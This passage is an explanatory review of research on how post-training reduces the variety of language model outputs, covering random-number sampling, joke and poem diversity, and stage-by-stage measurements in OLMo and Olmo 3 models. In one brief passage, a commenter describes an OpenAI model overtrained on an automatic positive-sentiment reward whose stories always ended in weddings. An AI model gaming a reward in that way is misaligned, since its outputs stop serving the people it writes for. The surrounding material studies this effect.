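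Ordinary prompting for a joke about cars produced the same pun about a fork in the road all five times, while verbalized sampling produced five different puns. Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as ordinary prompting on a measure of diversity in meaning, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. After preference training, Tülu 3 retained 24% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompting and 67% with verbalized sampling.

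Human judges agreed that the outputs were more varied. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have mattered more.

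*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, was less favourable to verbalized sampling, which asks a model for probabilities along with its answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, and with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked only to list them all and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. The researchers left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did no better than the simpler request.

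The success of these prompts shows that the model could still give unusual answers, such as other car jokes, without further training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on questions such as "Name a US state", the more varied answers were also almost all correct. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike models' open-ended answers are, had concluded that changing prompts was inadequate and that developers would need to change the training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined that conclusion in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity.

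This counts against the data-gap account for jokes, stories and lists of states, though not for tasks where a longer list would only contain more failures. It doesn't show that raters caused the collapse, because a model narrowed by uniform example answers would probably also give more varied answers to the same prompts. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, the first four are in its context by the time it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them.

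### Ratings of one answer at a time

Even raters with no preference for familiar answers would give a model no reason to vary its answers, because they judge each answer to a prompt by itself, without seeing what the model told anyone else. A thousand raters might each give the fork-in-the-road pun a decent score, and a model that told it to all of them would get that score every time.

The same goes for a coin flip. Without a KL penalty, no pair of rewards can make 50/50 odds the only best policy, because the best policy always picks the side with the higher reward, or any odds are equally good if the rewards are equal. With a penalty, equal rewards only preserve the odds the model started with.

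Even raters who preferred unusual answers wouldn't ensure variety, because a model could learn one surprising joke from them and tell it to everyone. To reward variety, a developer has to score a set of answers together or make an answer's reward depend on how often the model gives it, as inverse probability scaling does.

Typicality bias needs a human rater or a model that stands in for one, so it can't explain a loss of variety under RLVR or during SFT on examples that nobody rated. The single-answer limit also applies to automatic tests, because they score each program separately.

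## Comparisons of finished models with their untuned versions

If raters prefer familiar answers and reward training amplifies that preference, a tuned model should give unusual answers less often than its base model. Most comparisons since 2022 have found this, but it is much harder to tell from them whether human feedback was the cause.

### The 2022 post and its correction

Janus's post on mode collapse compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older OpenAI base model. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely. text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between 10% and 70% depending on the prompt. To test whether the model was imitating people, who are also bad at choosing random numbers, Janus rewrote the prompt so that a fair die supplied the number. The model's most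 likely answer was then the highest number on the die.

Stories lost variety in a similar way. Janus tried to generate one narrated by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired, but in text-davinci-002's versions the lawyer kept leaving almost as soon as the story began. OpenAI probably hadn't trained the model on stories like this, so Janus concluded that the loss of variety extended beyond the training examples. Raising the temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, didn't restore variety. In one test, a temperature of 1.4 hardly changed the answers, and 1.9 made them incoherent.

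Text-davinci-002 gave the answer shown in one of the post's examples less often than the post suggested. In the example, the model was asked "Are bugs real?" and insisted that there was no one answer. A commenter checked the probabilities and found that only about 36% of replies began that way, while about half stated plainly that bugs are real. Another reader had guessed from the post that the first figure would be 90%.

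The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF, which OpenAI had not used on this model. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed out the mistake. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* says that Janus should have been less certain, given how little OpenAI had published.

OpenAI then released a successor, text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* If RLHF was the main cause of mode collapse, text-davinci-003 should have been at least as repetitive as text-davinci-002.

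### The 2023 rebuttal

A 2023 rebuttal on LessWrong compared the two tuned models with code-davinci-002, which commenters identified as the base model of both. It used five prompts meant to elicit a random number. Two came from Janus: a short question and answer, and a conversation with a friendly AI assistant. Another asked for a number "uniformly at random". The last two imitated a Python session and a command line in which a program was about to print a random number.

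text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. On one prompt the base model had the most concentrated probabilities of the three, although this result was weak because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer that prompt with a number. On the other four prompts, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones.

The rebuttal also reproduced the departing lawyer result with davinci, which had no instruction tuning. The lawyer left in six of ten continuations, and three others became repetitive. But this test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model choose mostly its most likely words, so it is poor evidence of how davinci behaves at ordinary settings.

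In theory, RLHF could preserve more variety than supervised fine-tuning because it usually includes a KL penalty, which supervised fine-tuning ordinarily lacks. But RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty can only protect the variety that remains.

One commenter replied that text-davinci-003 was obviously collapsed to anyone who used it for poetry. The commenter had spent a few hours generating Japanese waka verse and got nothing usable from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and even poetic forms. The commenter also questioned the rebuttal's reliance on how widely a model spread its probability over the next fragment of text, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still always reach the same outcome. The commenter's example was an OpenAI model, overtrained to score well on an automatic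 measure of positive sentiment, whose stories ended in wedding parties however they began.

The rebuttal's author replied that they had not meant to deny mode collapse. They had tried to compare answers by meaning, but gave up because the software put similar answers far apart. After OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, the author added that the report did contain an example of an RLHF model with more concentrated probabilities.

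This exchange is probably weak evidence. It rested on a few prompts and models, and OpenAI had warned that it might have used different data for models trained with the same method. The rebuttal did show that a model with RLHF can be less collapsed than one without it, at least when asked for random numbers.

### Random numbers in open models

Later comparisons mostly use open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* computed the probability of each integer from 1 to 30 in the base and tuned versions of 15 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. It measures error as the share of probability that would have to move to make all 30 integers equally likely. Tuning increased this error in every pair, but by very different amounts. The error rose from 0.145 to 0.260 for SmolLM2-1.7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. The tuned Gemma gave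 17 a probability of over 99.9%, which made its error almost the largest possible.

Fine-tuning can change which random number a model is most likely to produce. One commenter on Janus's post had suggested that it mainly reinforces the answer that was already most likely, which seems to be wrong, or at least incomplete, for random numbers. Gemma's base version assigned 17 slightly less than an equal share of the probability. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 18%, but tuning reduced that to 0.04% and raised the probability of 15 to 99%. Across the 15 models, the probability of 17 rose in ten and fell in five.

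Tuning also seems to have taught the models to avoid certain numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, a typical base model chose multiples of 10 about 92% as often as uniform random choice would, while a typical tuned model almost never chose them. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers less often than others, and tuned models practically never chose them. The avoided numbers look insufficiently random, but they are not unusual in text. People also seem to rule out the ends of a range when they try to sound spontaneous, so the avoidance may have come from human-written examples or human ratings. The study couldn't test this because it had no access to the post-training data.

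### Games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested whether tuning hurts performance on tasks that call for unpredictability. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's tuned version and with three stages of Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model.

In one test, the models played rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities. Before each round, the program found the model's most likely move and played the move that beats it. In another test, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

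| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model also did best among the 8-billion-parameter models. SFT alone lowered the hide and seek score by 45 points but the rock paper scissors score by only 6, and DPO then lowered both scores considerably. The final RLVR stage of Tülu 3 made little difference to either.

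The results changed when the models wrote ten random numbers in one reply instead of a single number. Three of the tuned 70B models then used the numbers 0 to 10 more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, while the base model's most often contained three, as random sequences do.

West and Potts also held poetry contests. For each of four topics, people compared 15 short poems, five from the base model and five from each of two tuned models. They chose a base model poem as the most original on every topic, but never as the most pleasant. The base model's winning poem about coffee discussed adenosine and neurotransmitters, while all five coffee poems from Meta's tuned version opened with either "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight".

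The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but almost not at all with originality (−0.08). This differs a little from typicality bias. If these judges had supplied the training data, they would have rewarded pleasant poems without particularly penalizing original ones, and originality would have disappeared only because pleasant poems tend to be conventional. However, neither correlation is very reliable with only four contests.

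### From base model to full collapse

GPT-4o, which picked 42 in 78% of calls, has no public base version, so Jang and colleagues used open models to find out where the failure comes from. They gave each model five targets: an even choice among five options, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven splits among five options. They sampled each model 200 times per target and measured its distance from the target in the same way.

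| Model | Average error, base | Average error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A program that always gave the most likely answer would have an average error of 0.54, so the tuned Qwen model had collapsed about as far as it could. A program that ignored the stated odds and chose evenly among the options would score 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models. Most of the base models' advantage therefore came from spreading out their answers rather than from following the instructions. They beat the even-choice program on the 70/30 split, with errors of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08 against its 0.20, but did no better than it on the target whose most likely option had odds of 50%. Tuning helped in one case, bringing the Llama model within 0.02 of the 70/30 split.

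OLMo 2, which preceded the Olmo 3 models, has a public checkpoint after each stage. Its average error was 0.236 before post-training, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added only 0.03. The stages build on one another, so a later stage might have had a larger effect if it had come first.

Qwen2.5-Coder is evidence that more training alone did not cause the damage. It started from the same base model and was pretrained on trillions of further tokens, without instruction tuning. Its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

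Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning directly. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so the difference between the tuned and base weights is the complete effect of tuning. They kept the prompt the same and added fractions of this difference to the base weights, and in one case 125% of it.

| Share of the update added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
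| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to final version | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The errors grow fairly smoothly with the size of the update. The OLMo 2 row fits the narrow form of the suppression account particularly poorly, because that update contains no preference training. Enlarging it by a quarter raised the error to 0.410, about the same as adding the DPO stage did.

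### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

GPT-4o could describe distributions that it failed to sample from, and better prompts did not fix this when it gave one answer per call. Jang and colleagues tried eight methods, including telling it how skewed its earlier answers had been, naming the bias, showing it 20 well-distributed examples and asking it to reason step by step. The average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.03 when they asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves.

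GPT-4o's probabilities had collapsed almost entirely onto one option. With no instruction about odds, A was about 665 times as likely as B. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the odds rose to about 2.5 million to 1. Swapping the two percentages made the model produce B every time. It seems to have treated the instruction as a clue to the right answer. Turning the 2.5-million-to-1 odds into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

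Under one of the eight prompts, the model had to choose a random number between 0 and 1, then give the answer whose range contained it. For the 70/30 split, any number up to 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o followed this algorithm correctly, but every number it chose was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

For this task, the evidence favours the view that tuned models have the relevant information but don't use it when giving a single answer. If the training data lacked that information, the models should also fail when describing the targets, and they don't. The base version of Llama described all five targets reasonably well, with errors of 0.17 or less, so it had the information before instruction tuning. Tuning improved its descriptions of four of the five targets but made its single answers worse on average.

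However, GPT-4o was constructing lists with the right proportions rather than drawing at random. Its lists of 20 came out in nearly the same order every time, and for a coin flip it tended to alternate heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the failure returned in full, with an error of 0.60 for the choice among five equally likely options.

Llama's base version had an error of 0.11 when choosing evenly among five options and 0.05 when simulating a coin flip, while its tuned version had errors of 0.45 and 0.41. This is strong evidence that the model could spread its answers before tuning. The evidence is weaker for uneven five-way splits, because the base models could describe those targets but did not sample from them well either.

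Training can repair the failure quickly, which also suggests that the models lack little of the needed ability. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw numbers from 24 families of probability distributions. One version of the training took only 189 updates to a small set of added weights. On 12 families left out of this training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, although the training had contained only numbers. Performance on other tasks sometimes got worse, especially in arithmetic. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because fine-tuning can teach new skills as well as restore old ones.

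Rewording a question also makes the answers somewhat more varied. In 57% of cases, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times when it played the same imaginary survey respondent answering the same question. Jang and colleagues then varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description. The error against real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to those between real ones, which suggests the extra variety was not just noise.

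### Method, data and prompt format

These results are hard to attribute to RLHF in the strict sense, because neither tuned model is a clear case of reinforcement learning against a reward model. Mistral's tuned version, apparently made without RLHF, lost more than Llama's, which Jang and colleagues call "RLHF-based". But West and Potts list Meta's training methods as SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best for further training.

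Gwern's point about copying could still explain Mistral's loss, but this comparison can't test it. An account that relies on this indirect route for both Mistral and the SFT stage of OLMo 2 is no longer really an account of what reward training does. The narrow-demonstration account explains both cases more simply.

The base models' own errors are less of a problem for the suppression account, under which post-training makes models worse at sampling, as it did here. However, those errors show that the models did not fully learn the task in pretraining, so restoring a tuned model to its base state would not make it a good sampler.

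Prompt format complicates most of these comparisons. Base models often don't follow bare instructions, so researchers give them worked examples or differently worded requests, while tuned models receive a chat template. Janus had found that text-davinci-002 gave much more even random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session, but most of the benefit disappeared when the same code appeared inside a chat. The experiment with fractional updates gives a rough idea of how much format contributes. Tuned Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.459 with the base model's prompt and 0.540 with its usual chat template, so about a quarter of its total deterioration might be due to format. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.317 and 0.321.

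The effects of method and data are harder to separate, because developers change both at every stage. OLMo 2's DPO stage used a different training objective from its SFT stage, and also different prompts and answers, so either the objective or the data could have caused the larger error afterwards. One of the two methods that Baldelli and colleagues tested was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They drew fresh answers from the target distribution each time a prompt came up and trained the model to imitate them, and the model's answers became more varied. SFT therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs, and when it does, the training examples are probably the cause.

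Tuned models from different companies also differ greatly in how varied their answers are. Asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from fair draws, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Both companies train their models heavily, so post-training evidently doesn't always make a model settle on one number. Without access to the models' base versions and training data, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI preserved the variety or restored it later.

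## Experiments that measure each training stage separately

Researchers who train a model themselves, or have a checkpoint from every stage, can measure what each stage does to the same model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They fine-tuned Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF to the fine-tuned model, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

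They also tried best-of-16 selection, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method uses the same human preferences as RLHF but doesn't change the model's probabilities. If best-of-16 preserves variety and RLHF doesn't, the preferences alone can't explain the loss of variety.

### Less variety, better performance

Kirk and colleagues measured variety in meaning with a separate model that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of lists, so 0 means that all the texts mean the same thing. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the RLHF model's summaries scored far lower than the SFT model's. The same happened with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters,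 the score was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF.

RLHF reduced variety much less across summaries of different posts than across repeated summaries of one post. For different posts, best-of-16 was about as varied as SFT, so the reinforcement learning probably caused the reduction. But Kirk and colleagues gave no best-of-16 score for repeated summaries of one post.

Kirk and colleagues tried four values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1, and found that higher penalties gave less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones too. A stronger penalty should have increased variety by keeping the model closer to the more varied SFT model. They don't explain the result. Training may not have come close to the optimum that the formula describes. If so, β doesn't reliably predict how much variety remains.

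They also tested how well the models performed on unfamiliar material, using GPT-4 to compare outputs with reference answers. All the summarizers did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. For instruction following, they used LLaMA models that another group had trained with SFT and RLHF. RLHF beat SFT on every set of instructions. Its lead in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 percentage points on instructions from other sources, and its performance fell much less than SFT's on instructions with several steps. RLHF's advantage grew with distance from the training data, but this was clear only for the multi-step instructions.

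GPT-4's ratings may overstate RLHF's advantage on news summaries. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary above the reference 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

The suppression account usually combines two claims, which these results separate. The first is that reward training makes a model's answers to a given prompt more alike, which Kirk and colleagues found for summaries. The second is that it makes models worse at unusual tasks, but their evidence suggests the opposite, since RLHF helped most on the least familiar instructions. A model can give 16 nearly identical answers to a strange request, all of them good. However, although the multi-step instructions were unlike the training prompts, they didn't call for answers that a typical rater would find odd.

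Kirk and colleagues didn't measure how varied the base model's outputs were, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. They found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts.

### Disagreement over the costliest stage

Later studies disagree about which stage removes the most variety, partly because they measure different things. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured both how widely a model spreads its probability over the next fragment of text and how much its complete outputs differ. SFT and reward-based training affected the two measures differently. This supports the LessWrong commenter who questioned using next-fragment probabilities to measure variety.

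*Mind the Gap* (2025), which studied story writing, found that DPO reduced diversity much more than SFT did in two OLMo models. After DPO, the stories covered a much smaller part of the range found in a set of reference texts. For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity to SFT. Pass@1 improved during fine-tuning while pass@k quickly deteriorated, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore pass@k.

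*I've Seen How This Goes* measures variety by how surprising each further answer is to a language model that has already read the earlier ones. Its predictions were registered in advance, and variety fell at every stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR) on both sets of prompts. Jang and colleagues had found the same order of decline in OLMo 2's randomly sampled outputs, though RLVR had only a small effect.

### Three training routes from one base model

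Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and code, and scored how much the answers varied in meaning, as Kirk and colleagues did.

The models belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT stage used the 2.3 million solutions from two teacher models. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For the six RL-Zero models, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety,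 averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By another measure, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, compared with about 1.8 for a finished Think or Instruct model. The wording often became more varied even as the answers became more similar in meaning. For stories, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

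The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned weights, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, so its own SFT stage raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This increase is some of the best evidence in the study for the narrow-demonstration account, because the examples in that stage came from more sources.

However, the test doesn't isolate a single cause. The new examples also left out the written reasoning and added practice in calling other software, and retraining a collapsed model might restore some variety regardless of the data. The recovery was also uneven. Variety in news summaries rose from 0.083 to 0.223, but on a set of real user requests it fell further, from 0.160 to 0.129.

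DPO shows the opposite pattern. It removed 23 points from the Instruct line, more than a third of the variety that SFT had left, but only 4 from the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had little variety left to lose, and that the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what those models already wrote. The two lines finished at almost the same level. In the abstract, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse. In the discussion, they make a narrower claim that fits the results better: the data determine when variety disappears and how sharply, but not how much is left at the end.

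These experiments do not test RLHF in the strict sense. The reinforcement learning stage used automatic checks and had no KL penalty. DPO comes closest to training on human feedback, but a GPT model judged some of the Instruct line's preference pairs. The DPO figures are therefore evidence about training on preferences, whether from people or a model.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning

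The 93% for RL-Zero is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had hardly changed in other respects and the training may have had little opportunity to narrow their outputs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models got between 50% and 61% of first attempts right, compared with 56% for the base model. In story writing, an AI judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

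A more informative RL-Zero run trained for longer on code, and its single-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its programs overall were at least as varied in meaning as the base model's. Its correct programs were about as varied in structure as the base model's few correct ones (0.58 compared with 0.59), but less varied in meaning (0.07 compared with 0.12). So reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without much loss of variety, at least on this task.

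The type of reward also seems to matter. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the reward is. But most reward types had only one run, so other differences between the runs could also explain it.

### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

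Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from the loss of valid alternatives by calculating variety twice, once for all the answers and once for only the correct ones. The share of the drop that remains among correct answers is

(fall in variety among correct answers) / (fall in variety among all answers)

A share near 1 means the model has lost valid alternatives, and a share near 0 means it has mostly stopped making varied mistakes.

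On IFEval, which tests whether answers satisfy checkable constraints such as a required format, the paper reports that 83% of the fall in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure appears to be a mistake. According to the scores in the paper's appendix, the finished Think model's variety on MBPP fell by 0.202 overall (from 0.291 to 0.089) and by 0.132 among correct programs (from 0.196 to 0.064), which gives a share of 65%. The same calculation gives 62% for the Instruct model, so 38% is probably the share that came from removing errors. For IFEval, the appendix implies 91% to 95%, somewhat more than the figure in the text.

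The method can measure variety among correct answers only when a model gives at least two, so the base model's score leaves out problems that it rarely solves. The comparison therefore uses partly different problems for each model, especially in programming, where the base model often fails.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference-tuned models have more variety in meaning than SFT or base models once low-quality outputs are excluded. This appears to contradict the results above, but the studies measure variety differently. Suppose a base model gives three good answers, all different, and a tuned model gives 15 good answers of five kinds. The tuned model gives more kinds of good answer, but two of its good answers picked at random are more likely to be of the same kind. The 2025 study attributes the gain to tuned models producing more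 good outputs, and found no increase in variety among the good ones.

Losing variety makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, but hardly changed the finished Think model's score, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same and it was already right so often that it had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer usually lowered the score, because models repeated the misconception.

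Pass@16 mostly didn't fall after SFT on these tasks, unlike pass@k in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*. On a set of algebra problems, it rose from 76% for the base model to between 79% and 83% after SFT. A model can lose much of its variety and still solve more problems within 16 attempts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed.

### The exception in mathematics

In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning reduced variety on GSM8K by 37% of the base model's level, by far the largest fall in any of the study's reinforcement learning stages. Part of that fall reversed the 21-point gain that DPO had just produced.

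Fewer mistakes explain almost none of the drop in variety during this stage. The share of correct answers rose only from 77% to 80%, and variety fell by 0.063 both among all answers (from 0.141 to 0.078) and among correct ones (from 0.137 to 0.074). Karouzos and colleagues think the automatic reward concentrated the model's probability on the dominant correct strategy. That fits the theoretical predictions for equal rewards without a KL penalty.

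This supports the broad form of the suppression account on one task. The same kind of training did not change the Think line's variety on GSM8K, which had already fallen to 30% of the base model's level. On most tasks, the Think models' outputs became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning. *I've Seen How This Goes* found a decline in variety at this stage, as in the Instruct line, so the effect may depend on how much variety a model has left when the stage begins.

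### Whether variety returns when a model stops reasoning aloud

Think models also differ from Instruct models in format, because they reason before answering. To test whether this explained the collapse in variety, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that variety didn't recover on any task, and conclude that training had built the collapse into the weights.

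Their scores support this for mathematics, code and most open-ended tasks, but not for summaries. When the finished Think model summarized without reasoning, its variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles, compared with 0.353 and 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred 38% of the Reddit summaries to the reference when the model reasoned, but 12.5% when it didn't, so some of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries. Even so, the model could produce much more varied text than it normally did.

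### Changing only the examples

The Olmo 3 comparison can't show that the number of teachers caused the Think line's collapse, because the datasets differed in too many other ways. A better test is to fine-tune the same model on examples from either few or many sources. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on AI-written text from diverse sources reduced collapse and preserved more of the breadth of the model's outputs.

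Skobelev and colleagues went further and used human answers as the target. They define a model's collision probability as the chance that two of its independent answers to the same question match. A model with a higher collision probability than the people it is imitating is too repetitive, and one with a lower collision probability is too varied. They prove that

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

where C is the collision probability and KL is the divergence from the human distribution to the model's. SFT on a random sample of human answers works to reduce this divergence, so with enough data the model's variety must approach the human level. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, and two people match 30% of the time, the model's answers must match between 20% and 40% of the time.

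With little data, differences between training runs push the average model towards repetition, but a model that starts out with very evenly spread probabilities can remain too varied. According to this analysis, SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model.

They tested this by fine-tuning their four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as respondents from the same demographic group agreed with each other. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Very small datasets could increase repetition, and one model that had started near the human level became more than twice as repetitive on a US survey before it recovered. Training on human solutions also moved all four models' programs closer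 to the human level, whether they were initially too varied or too repetitive.

Ordinary post-training data often has features that could make it too uniform, such as a single answer per prompt and a small number of AI teachers, though these results don't show that it is too uniform. The surveys, by contrast, had thousands of respondents answering the same questions.

The narrow-demonstration account therefore explains much, but not all, of the loss. In the Think line, SFT accounts for the whole net loss. In the Instruct line, it accounts for 38 of the 66 points lost, DPO for 23 and reinforcement learning for 5. Broader examples left more variety after SFT, but preference training then removed much of that extra variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) also suggests that better examples aren't enough. Even models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity converged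 on the same emotional arcs and types of opening in their stories, and a preliminary diagnosis traced this to preferences that training had amplified.

Some of the Think line's SFT loss may also come indirectly from reward training, because one of its two teachers was DeepSeek-R1.

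## Experiments that tell a model to depart from its default

If post-training makes models avoid unusual answers, the effect should be easiest to see when a user plainly asks for one. Gwern's standard example was the prompt "write a non-rhyming poem", which he gave ChatGPT every week for about a year, until early 2024. He almost always got rhymes. When he complained, ChatGPT kept rhyming, even when it could correctly identify the rhyming words.

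Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked ChatGPT for 20 lines about breakfast in the style of *Paradise Lost*, which doesn't rhyme, and got rhyming couplets. Walsh, Preus and Gronski generated 5,760 poems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for their paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* and reported that both models tended to rhyme unless told not to, and sometimes rhymed even then. About 60% of GPT-4's stanzas had four lines, compared with 17% in a sample of human poems.

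Gwern tried to show that tuning was responsible by giving GPT-4 and davinci-002 the same opening, which introduced a non-rhyming, free-verse poem called "Pizza". davinci-002 is a weaker OpenAI model that the company describes as not trained to follow instructions. It wrote an unrhymed poem that soon broke off into an unrelated announcement. GPT-4 ended its poem by rhyming "meal", "real", "appeal" and "zeal". The comparison is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it uses only one poem from each model and the models differ in much more than their tuning.

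The AI safety researcher Jeff Ladish (2023) got GPT-4 to write unrhymed verse by first asking for a list of words that didn't rhyme, then for a poem whose lines ended in them. The same method failed with GPT-3.5. A reply to Ladish suggested asking for "free verse", but Gwern's pizza prompt had included that phrase and GPT-4 still rhymed. Another user first asked ChatGPT whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to such a request. ChatGPT answered no, then wrote a poem that didn't rhyme. Gwern warned that it takes about ten attempts to tell whether a trick like this works or the user got lucky.

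He estimated that ChatGPT's success rate rose from zero to nearly half during 2024, and he thought Google's chatbot might already follow the instruction reliably. Nobody seems to have published a test of this prompt on late-2026 models, so the example may well be out of date.

### Training models towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) directly tested how training affects models' responses to this kind of instruction. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions cover six dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and deference to authority versus equal standing.

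For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 copies per training setup. They then told each copy to answer according to one side or the other, and that any answer conflicting with the stated principle was wrong, whatever the model would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right answer for both sides, so a model that always gave its default answer would score zero.

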